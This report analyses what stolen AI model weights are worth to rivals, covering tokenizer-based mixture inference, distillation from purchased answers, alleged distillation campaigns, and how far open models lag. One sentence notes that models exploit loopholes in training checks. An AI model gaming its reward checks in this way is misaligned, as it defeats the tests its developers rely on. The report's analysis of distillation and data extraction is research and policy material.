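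Microsoft even disclosed the mixture of one variant: about 40 percent web text, 20 percent code and 40 percent synthetic text. But it did not release the synthetic text or the full set of prompts, so outsiders could learn little from the synthetic text's share about how to build an equivalent.

In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, tried to make something similar. Its corpus, Cosmopedia, has 25 billion tokens and took more than 10,000 hours on H100 chips to generate, or about $20,000 at $2 an hour. The company then trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on it. *cosmo 1b*, Hugging Face's description of the model, acknowledges that the model performed worse than the smaller phi-1.5. It suggests that the difference might come from the model used to write the text, the choice of topics or the prompts, none of which would appear in a table of shares.

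In DatologyAI's results for models of 8 billion parameters, its own synthetic corpus beat Cosmopedia by up to 5.1 points. This doesn't measure Microsoft's lead, but it shows that two synthetic corpora can produce quite different models.

### Inferring the mixture from a tokenizer

Rivals may be able to learn something about a mixture without a leak. Many developers publish their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. To build one, a developer typically starts with single bytes (roughly, single characters) and runs a program that merges the most common neighbouring pair in a large sample of text into a new token. The program repeats this tens of thousands of times, and the order of the merges depends on what was in the sample.

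Hayase and colleagues use that order to work backwards. Suppose a sample contained only English and Python code, with these invented frequencies per thousand pairs:

| Pair | English | Python |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 5 |
| space + space | 10 | 50 |
| i + n | 25 | 10 |

If the tokenizer merged "th" before the double space, "th" must have been more common in the whole sample. If e is the share of English, then 30e + 5(1 − e) is at least 10e + 50(1 − e), so English made up at least 69 percent. If the tokenizer then merged the double space before "in", English made up at most 73 percent by the same reasoning. With thousands of merges, a program can narrow down the shares of many sources at once.

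In tests on tokenizers with known mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, the error was about 1.3 points, compared with 20 for random guessing. Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. They estimated that code made up 63 percent of the sample for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and that languages other than English made up 39 percent of the sample for GPT-4o's.

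These estimates describe the data used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. For LLaMA, the method gives 23 percent books and 11 percent web pages, whereas Meta reported 4.5 percent books and 82 percent web pages for the model. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different sample. The method also needs example text from each source, and its error grows when the examples differ from the text the developer used. A developer can prevent others from using the method by keeping its tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

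### Inferring training data from weights

Someone with a model's weights can try to find text that would have changed them in a similar way to the original training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an outsider has the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a task. The difference between the two sets shows the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. A program calculates how training on each document in a public collection would move them, then picks a set of documents whose combined effect is in the same direction.

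Morris and colleagues chose 1,000 passages from 10,000 taken from Wikipedia, had the fine-tuned model label them, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the result:

| Task | Random passages | Chosen passages | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news stories by topic | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries by type | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Telling good film reviews from bad | 55% | 64% | 81% |

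Without using any of the original data, the substitute closed almost two-thirds of the gap between random passages and that data on news stories, but only a third of it on film reviews.

The method gives a rival replacement data for a narrow task, not the pretraining mixture. Pretraining has no earlier trained model to compare with, and Morris and colleagues note that a model may be too small to memorise all the text it saw. They also assume the outsider knows how many training steps the developer used and which algorithm adjusted the weights. A thief with only the final weights of a closed model would lack the earlier model needed for the comparison, unless the owner had built on a public one.

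### Post-training data

A list of sources helps least with post-training. A rival can download Wikipedia after seeing it on a pretraining list, but if a post-training list includes "chemistry problems written by experts, 9 percent", the rival still has to find chemists to write the problems. At four hours each, five thousand problems would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work for one person. Bucknall and colleagues single out data based on human feedback as especially costly to assemble. They also point out that some developers have data from their own services, such as Google's YouTube, which a rival can't simply collect.

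Reinforcement learning often needs environments as well as text. An environment consists of a task, a setting in which the model can act, and a way to check the result. For a programming task, that might be a copy of a faulty software project, the tools to change it, and tests that pass only when the model has fixed the fault. Knowing that 30 percent of the tasks involve repairing software doesn't give a competitor the projects, tools or tests.

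The owner's mixture might also be wrong for the rival's model. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team found that a model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. A weaker model would need easier problems, so it could learn very little from a set that suited the owner's model.

However, very small models would fail nearly all difficult tasks, so a rival can't use them to find good proportions for those tasks. Trials with larger models cost more, so a leaked list could save a well-supplied rival more money here than in pretraining. It could also show a rival which kinds of task to commission first. But if the leader's product has suddenly become much better at spreadsheets, a rival can guess that spreadsheet tasks are on the list.

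## How much can a rival copy from a model's answers alone?

If a company sells access to a leading model, a rival can buy the model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Under the substitute rule, stolen weights are worth only what they add to the rival's best alternative, so the more distillation can provide, the less theft can be worth.

Sellers usually forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, so a distilled model may not be a lawful substitute. Lawyers disagree about whether distillation can also be trade secret theft. But a company willing to steal weights would presumably be willing to break a contract, so it would still weigh distillation against stealing the weights.

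### From answers to a new model

A developer starts with a model it has pretrained or downloaded, called the student, and chooses a stronger model as the teacher. It writes prompts, such as 200,000 programming tasks, that cover the skills it wants, and collects the teacher's answers. It discards bad answers, such as programs that fail their tests, and trains the student on the rest much as in pretraining. Each correction makes the token the teacher wrote a little more probable.

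The original method used more information. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the two models give these invented probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Teacher | Student before training |
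|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 60% |
| Sydney | 7% | 30% |
| Melbourne | 2% | 5% |
| All others | 1% | 5% |

Someone who buys the answer will probably just get "Canberra". Training on that answer pushes the student towards 100 percent for Canberra and zero for everything else. Someone who has the teacher's weights can read its whole column and push the student towards 90, 7, 2 and 1. The two methods minimise different losses:

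*Loss from text = −log(student's probability for the teacher's word)*

*Loss from probabilities = −sum over all words of [teacher's probability × log(student's probability)]*

The second loss is the average of the first over many answers to the same prompt, so a buyer who asked often enough would get almost the same information. But it might take about a thousand answers to measure Melbourne's 2 percent to within half a percentage point. Someone with the weights can compute the exact figure at once, for every word of every answer.

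A rival with the weights can also have the student attempt a problem, then look up the probability the teacher assigns to each token of the attempt. This gives the student feedback on every step of its own work, instead of only a finished answer to imitate.

Matching probabilities is difficult when the teacher and student split text into different tokens. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the Nous Research forum, describes two solutions, translating between the two sets of tokens and training the student to imitate the numbers inside the teacher's intermediate layers. The second also requires the teacher's weights. Training on plain text avoids the problem because the student can split it into its own tokens.

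### Smaller copies of R1

DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model, R1, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI estimates that this took around 4 billion tokens of text, less than a thousandth of what the Olmo team used to pretrain its 32-billion-parameter model. The Qwen models had already been pretrained, so they needed the answers only to learn how to reason through problems.

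| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

MATH is a set of competition problems, most of which are easier than AIME problems. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 percent.

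The results depend heavily on the test. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH, but it scored almost two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME and only about nine points better than guessing on GPQA. A rival that tested its copy only on MATH would think it much closer to the original than it was.

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 percent on AIME after training on R1's answers. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead, it scored 47 percent, and the ByteDance and Tsinghua team's improved method reached 50 percent. For a model of this size, imitating a stronger model added over 20 points more than either team's reinforcement learning.

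### How much computing distillation saves

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage. It concluded, with little confidence, that distillation probably narrows such a gap severalfold but does not close it.

Its evidence comes from three cases, the first of which is the Qwen students. Without a teacher, a developer would need several times as much pretraining compute to match their GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times as much to match their MATH scores. Epoch AI distrusts the larger figure because the two estimates differ so widely.

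The Olmo 3 models outperformed the best open models of their size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so it probably accounts for less than the full sixfold reduction in tokens.

OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its own larger ones. Judging by their speed, the mini models may have several times fewer parameters. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially tests of factual recall.

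These cases measure savings in computing, data and parameters respectively, so they can't be averaged. OpenAI had its teacher models' weights, so it could have used their full output probabilities. An outsider with only the text might save less.

Even a several-fold saving from distillation would greatly reduce what stolen weights are worth. If distillation cut the cost of a $350 million training run by a factor of five, a rival could train a comparable model for $70 million plus the price of the answers. Stealing the weights would then save the rival that amount rather than $350 million. If the distilled model were worse than the original, stealing the weights would also gain the rival whatever extra profit the original could earn.

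Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on popular tests but less well elsewhere. It also doubts that a model could keep a broad set of skills at a hundredth of its teacher's size. A rival with very few chips could therefore copy some useful skills but not the whole model.

### What American developers allege

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using its model Claude to train their own (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 23 February 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a similar accusation against operators it linked to Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts.

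SCSP, an American policy organisation, combines the two disclosures in its October report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, and puts the total at more than 44.8 million exchanges. The separate figures add up to slightly more. All of these numbers come from Anthropic, and SCSP presents them as allegations.

Exchanges are a poor measure of how much a student could learn, because one may be a single line and another a long program. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. The table applies that length to all four companies:

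| Company | Alleged exchanges | Tokens, at 7,700 each | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000+ | 1.2 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million+ | 26 billion | Coding, tool use, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million+ | 100 billion | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million+ | 220 billion | Software engineering, long tasks |

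On these rough figures, MiniMax collected about 25 times as much text as it took to distil R1, while DeepSeek collected less than a third of what that took. DeepSeek could still have learned something useful about a narrow skill, but so little text probably doesn't explain the general quality of its models. The count covers only the activity on Claude that Anthropic detected.

The text would also have been cheap. Umans charges $15 per million tokens for Kimi K3's output, so 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. Even at five times that price, they would cost $7.5 million, about 5 percent of what MiniMax spent on research computing in the first nine months of 2025.

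Anthropic also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Someone stealing weights would have had to break in again to get the new model.

In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went on sale on 1 July and K3 appeared on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Several researchers also objected that officials had offered no evidence and that copyright doesn't protect a model's output.

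Xian's reply rules out that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable 5's answers, but Moonshot could still have used some of them late in training. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. K3 uses 104 billion parameters, so training it on 4 billion tokens of answers would take about 2,800 hours on one H800 chip, or less than three hours on 1,024 of them. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes the American allegation as being about post-training. Two weeks could be enough for that, but this doesn't show that Moonshot did it.

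In September, three American security agencies issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of how they develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Caixin Global lists the more specific claims, including that DeepSeek had used distillation since late 2024 to produce training data for R1, and that Moonshot had used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o for Kimi K2. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and common technique.

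OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, alleging wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). A month later, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story, names the models as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The claim comes from unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Neither company had commented by the next day, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

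The dates make this claim plausible. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* puts Astra's release in early September, about six weeks before DeepSeek launched its model on 17 October. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more post-training, the stage where a teacher model's answers would be most useful.

But K3.1 Pro beat Astra by more than seven points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A model trained only to imitate Astra would be unlikely to do that, so if Moonshot did use Astra's answers, it probably also did a good deal of its own training or used answers from other models.

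Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it could discredit a technique that universities and companies use openly. Anthropic itself says that leading developers routinely distil their own models. SCSP distinguishes authorised from unauthorised distillation, and objects to companies that use deception to get the answers.

### How much of Chinese progress comes from distillation?

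Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and works on the Olmo models, takes a position between those of the American agencies and the sceptics. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, February 2026), he attributed much of open models' progress to constant distillation from the best closed ones, but expected distillation to matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI quotes his view that the amount of text attributed to MiniMax could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

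A researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on other models' answers, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that a teacher's answers serve mainly as a "cold start" that gets the student solving some problems, and that the large gains then come from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour.

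A developer without a teacher model could also have its own model try each problem many times, train it on the successful attempts, and repeat. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 200 attempts will produce at least one success about 87 percent of the time. This takes more computing than buying a correct answer from a teacher model.

The Zyphra researcher adds that developers usually struggle more with building varied tasks, checking answers reliably and stopping models from exploiting loopholes in the checks than with getting a first success.

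Anthropic's account weakens this part of the argument. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, and these grades supply the reward for reinforcement learning. It also says distillers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. If so, a teacher model can help with some of the hardest parts of a rival's own training, as well as provide answers to imitate.

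The Qwen results also suggest that a teacher's value depends on the student's size. Reinforcement learning alone worked for the very large R1, but on the 32-billion-parameter model it worked far less well than imitation. Companies such as Moonshot train models larger than R1, so they may need a teacher less than developers of small models do.

The sceptics also point out that human experts can replace the teacher model. The Zyphra researcher notes that American developers buy worked solutions from experts through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, and thinks that China has enough experts for its developers to do the same. Chinese developers distil because it is much cheaper. At $15 per million tokens, a 7,700-token solution costs about 12 cents. An expert who took four hours at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $400, although a company would need far fewer expert solutions if it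 could use its own model to generate more from them.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing the ability to distill would set Chinese labs back only temporarily. Independent developers would suffer most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data from their own products. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, worries instead that the gains from distillation last. Each generation of distilled models becomes a base for the next, and models are beginning to help with AI research. MiniMax, for example, has said its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

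Test scores can't establish how much a rival gains from distillation. According to SCSP, Chinese models came within about 3 points of American ones on Epoch AI's combined index in January 2025 and were about 9 points behind by November. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation to late 2024, so the gap widened while distillation was allegedly under way. The gap might have widened more without it, and SCSP cautions that a narrowing gap does not show what caused it.

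tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into two parts. One comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models for research. They want to know how the gap would change if American developers slowed down. The part that depends on American models would presumably slow too, while the domestic part would not. They single out distillation because its influence may be significant and because it is relatively easy to restrict, but they don't estimate its share.

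If a competitor could replace a teacher model's answers with $100 million of expert work and extra computing, access to those answers is worth at most about $100 million to it, plus the profit it would lose to the delay. This is true even if the answers account for half of its model's improvement, so a competitor deciding whether to steal weights doesn't need to know that share.

### What the answers leave out

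Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and sellers of closed models commonly hide that reasoning or show only a summary. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer, a buyer may see only about 3 percent of the text. DeepSeek and anyone else who ran R1 could see its reasoning, so the Qwen results show what distillation can do under unusually good conditions.

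Anthropic alleges that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. An explanation written afterwards can be useful for training, but it may leave out the mistakes and corrections that led to the answer. Someone with the weights could run the model and read all of its reasoning.

A buyer also copies only the skills it thinks to ask about. If MiniMax collected mostly programming tasks, its student model wouldn't learn much about tax law from them. Stolen weights contain everything the owner trained into the model, including skills the thief discovers later.

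Epoch AI and Lambert both think a rival that trains on another model's answers still needs its own reinforcement learning to produce a model that can handle a wide range of tasks. That means building tasks and programs to check the results, and running the model through long series of attempts. Cursor needed a great deal of further training even though it started from Moonshot's weights. Stolen weights would include the results of the owner's reinforcement learning, so a thief content with the model as it is could skip this work.

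Restricting access to a model makes its weights more valuable to steal, but only if the rival can't learn from another model instead. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese companies moved to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls. Rivals can also learn from open models, which provide the full token probabilities that closed models usually withhold. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects developers to use open models more as teachers, and suggests that they may be easier to learn from because anyone can modify them.

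A rival can't start distilling a model until its owner releases it. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months before release, and a distiller then takes six weeks to imitate it, about the time between Astra's release and DeepSeek's update. A thief who copied the weights on the first day of internal use would have the model itself four and a half months before the distiller had an imitation.

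## How soon do followers catch up without stealing anything?

A rival can also do its own research, guided by what the leader has made public. The time this takes limits how long a stolen secret keeps its value. The main example is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI hid most of its method, but DeepSeek still matched most of its results within months.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, disclosed that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a problem before answering, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more computation per question. It also included a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards, the training problems or the model's size. Customers saw only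 a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full version.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes the method. The researchers started with V3 as it stood after pretraining and skipped the usual training on worked examples, because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. They gave the model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting the answer right and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO reinforced the better ones.

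Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer, although nothing in the rules rewarded length. They were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team started again from V3's base model and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples. That version scored only 59.0 percent on AIME, and several more rounds of training raised the score to 79.8 percent.

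DeepSeek also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately and searching through a tree of possible steps, but it could not make either method work well at scale. Many outsiders had guessed that OpenAI used one or the other.

DeepSeek's own comparison with the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, shows how close it came:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
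| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile | 96.6 | 96.3 |

In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the team reports that the extra training took 147,000 hours on H800 chips, which cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5 percent of the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3, the model it started from. The figure leaves out salaries and earlier trials on a smaller model. A leaked copy of OpenAI's recipe would therefore have saved DeepSeek very little money on the run itself, but it could have spared the team the trials, the dead ends and part of the four months.

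Four months may be the wrong figure, though. The preview of o1 scored only 45 percent on AIME, far below R1, and R1 came out 46 days after the full o1. But OpenAI's September announcement had already reported 74 percent for an unreleased version, and Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement.

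DeepSeek also had earlier work to build on. It had published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1 appeared. In an extended version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team acknowledges that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies intentionally including such material in the last phase of pretraining. American agencies have since alleged that DeepSeek used distillation for R1 as well.

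### What a success tells everyone else

OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning could produce this kind of reasoning, but did not tell DeepSeek how to set up the rewards. Epoch AI compares the effect of such a demonstration to the four-minute mile, because once one company has made a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put effort into repeating it.

Suppose there are ten plausible ways to train a new kind of model, and testing each one properly costs $20 million. A company thinks there is a one in ten chance that at least one of them works, and that success would be worth $500 million. The expected payoff is $50 million, but the company would probably spend the full $200 million and find nothing, so it doesn't start.

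Then a competitor demonstrates a working model. If the company knows only that one of the ten works, it can expect to spend about $110 million finding the right one. If the announcement narrows the list to three, the expected cost falls to $40 million. In that case, a leaked recipe would save the company about $20 million, because it would still have to pay for the successful attempt.

Researchers who know that a method has worked for someone else also have more reason to look for a bug after a bad result, rather than give up.

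A small group of academics reproduced another hidden method, the one behind AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. DeepMind showed its results at a competition in late 2020. According to Epoch AI, outsiders knew only that the program went directly from sets of related protein sequences to a structure, and that it used attention, the core mechanism of transformers. They did not know the detailed architecture, the loss functions or the innovations in training.

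Academics built RoseTTAFold within seven months of AlphaFold 2's appearance. On proteins from a structure-prediction competition, it scored 80.3 percent on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. They trained it for four weeks on 64 of Nvidia's V100 chips, or about 43,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $130,000.

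The ten points suggest that some of DeepMind's unpublished details mattered. But DeepMind published its method on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared. A thief who took the recipe just after the competition would have had it for less than eight months before everyone could read it.

### How far behind are free models?

Researchers have also measured the lag across many models, usually by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, the free substitutes for stolen weights.

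Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it plotted the highest score over time, for all models and for open models alone, and measured how long open models took to catch up. It counted an open model as having caught up if the remaining difference could be due to chance. By this standard, for example, DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, caught up with GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months.

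The average lag was 3.5 months (with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.3), or seven points on the index. The lag varied a great deal, and for a while in 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far the best open model had lagged behind the leading model on each day since 1 January. It measured the lag from the last date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better than that open model. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or eight points. It rose to six months if the open model's score had to be strictly higher.

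The measured lag depends on how it is defined. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. On raw scores, K2.6 was at least five months behind. But if a two-point difference counts as a tie because it could be chance, K2.6 was level with Gemini 3 Pro and the lag was shorter. Because Epoch AI changed its method, the rise in the estimated lag from three months to four may not mean much.

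The most recent figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, who uses an index by Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. He counts back from the day an open model's weights came out to the first day a public closed model had matched its score:

| Open model | Weights released | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
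| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows again until the next open release. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

Before K3, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). How far K3 undercuts those estimates depends on the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put K3 about six weeks behind on Artificial Analysis's main index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's. Agent tasks and short coding problems, both strengths of K3, make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind,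 based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50 percent success rate.

### Private tests show a longer lag

Developers can train their models to do well on tests that anyone can download, so several researchers have used tests whose questions are private. The post *how far behind are open models* covers 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For each one, it measures how long an open model took to reach a series of scores after a closed model had reached them. By mid-2026 the lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Part of the difference may be testing error, because people who run private tests often use outside hosts, and some hosts may run open models badly.

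The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own selection, which included private tests. It nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two of three mathematics contests, scoring 96 percent on both while GPT-5.5 scored 96 and 99. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78.

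Hacking is another skill in which the lag is longer than the general indexes suggest. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October. Kimi K3 did worse on hacking tasks than its general scores suggest. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

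Researchers also disagree about the trend. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. With each new era, the time open models took to match the first leading closed model roughly halved. The post on private tests, by contrast, finds that the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since. Both can be true, because closed models keep improving during an era, so a follower might match the first one quickly and still be far behind the newest.

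A thief who wants to sell ordinary coding help should therefore expect an equally good free model to appear within two to five months. For unfamiliar or specialised work, eight to ten months is more realistic.

### What a stolen model is worth as it ages

Stolen weights lose value even before a free model matches them, because customers can get the same results for less. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year.

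The new substitute can be equally good and much cheaper to use. AISI found that, on hacking tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 a task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. An owner can replace its model with a smaller one that performs as well, but a thief has only the original file. Better chips and serving software will reduce the cost of running the stolen model, though probably not 13-fold a year.

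Suppose a competitor steals a model on the day of its release and sells 10 million tasks a month. Each task takes 10 cents of chip time and at first sells for $1. The competitor has no other model that can do this work, and the price falls at Epoch's average rate:

*Price after m months = starting price ÷ 13^(m/12)*

After four months the price is 43 cents, so the competitor makes 33 cents on each task, or $3.3 million a month. The last three columns show the total profit that a copy stolen at each date would still bring in, depending on when a free model of equal quality and running cost appears:

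| Months after release | Price per task | Monthly profit | Free equal at 4 months | Free equal at 8 months | No free equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $9.0 million | $23 million | $30 million | $31 million |
| 4 | $0.43 | $3.3 million | 0 | $7 million | $8 million |
| 8 | $0.18 | $0.8 million | 0 | 0 | $1 million |
| 12 | $0.08 | Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if no free model of equal quality ever appears, the price falls below the chip cost after about eleven months, and the competitor would do better to stop running the stolen model. Most of the profit comes early, so if the competitor needs a month to get the model running, it loses $8 million, more than a third of what the theft is worth if the lag is four months.

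The example probably overstates the value, because most competitors could earn something with an older free model in the meantime. It would understate the value of a model stolen before release, since the thief could use it for months before the price started to fall.

A company that uses the stolen model privately doesn't depend on the selling price, but it would still compare the cost of running it with the cost of running newer models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A year after the theft, the company might get the same quality from a free model on an office computer.

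### Catching up with less computing

A short lag doesn't mean followers are about to overtake the leaders. Epoch AI argues that copying other companies' innovations can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. A follower that understood a new model's methods perfectly on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep improving in that time. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

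Epoch AI cites a study which found that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when others working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. This suggests that the benefit from others' research is far too small to replace ten times as much computing, though market value isn't a direct measure of progress in AI.

R1 looks like a counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. General progress in algorithms explains little of this difference. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, four months of progress saves about 30 percent, while the saving from o1 to R1 would be 90 percent. Epoch AI treats reasoning as a possible exception because it improved efficiency far more than most innovations do.

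Even if a follower stays four months behind for years, a free substitute for each stolen model would still arrive four months after the original. Epoch's argument matters more for the value of a leaked recipe. If a follower would have caught up in four months anyway, and training takes three months, a recipe stolen on release day brings its model forward by only one month, while stolen weights bring it forward by nearly four. With a lag of eight months, the recipe would save the follower five months and the weights nearly eight.

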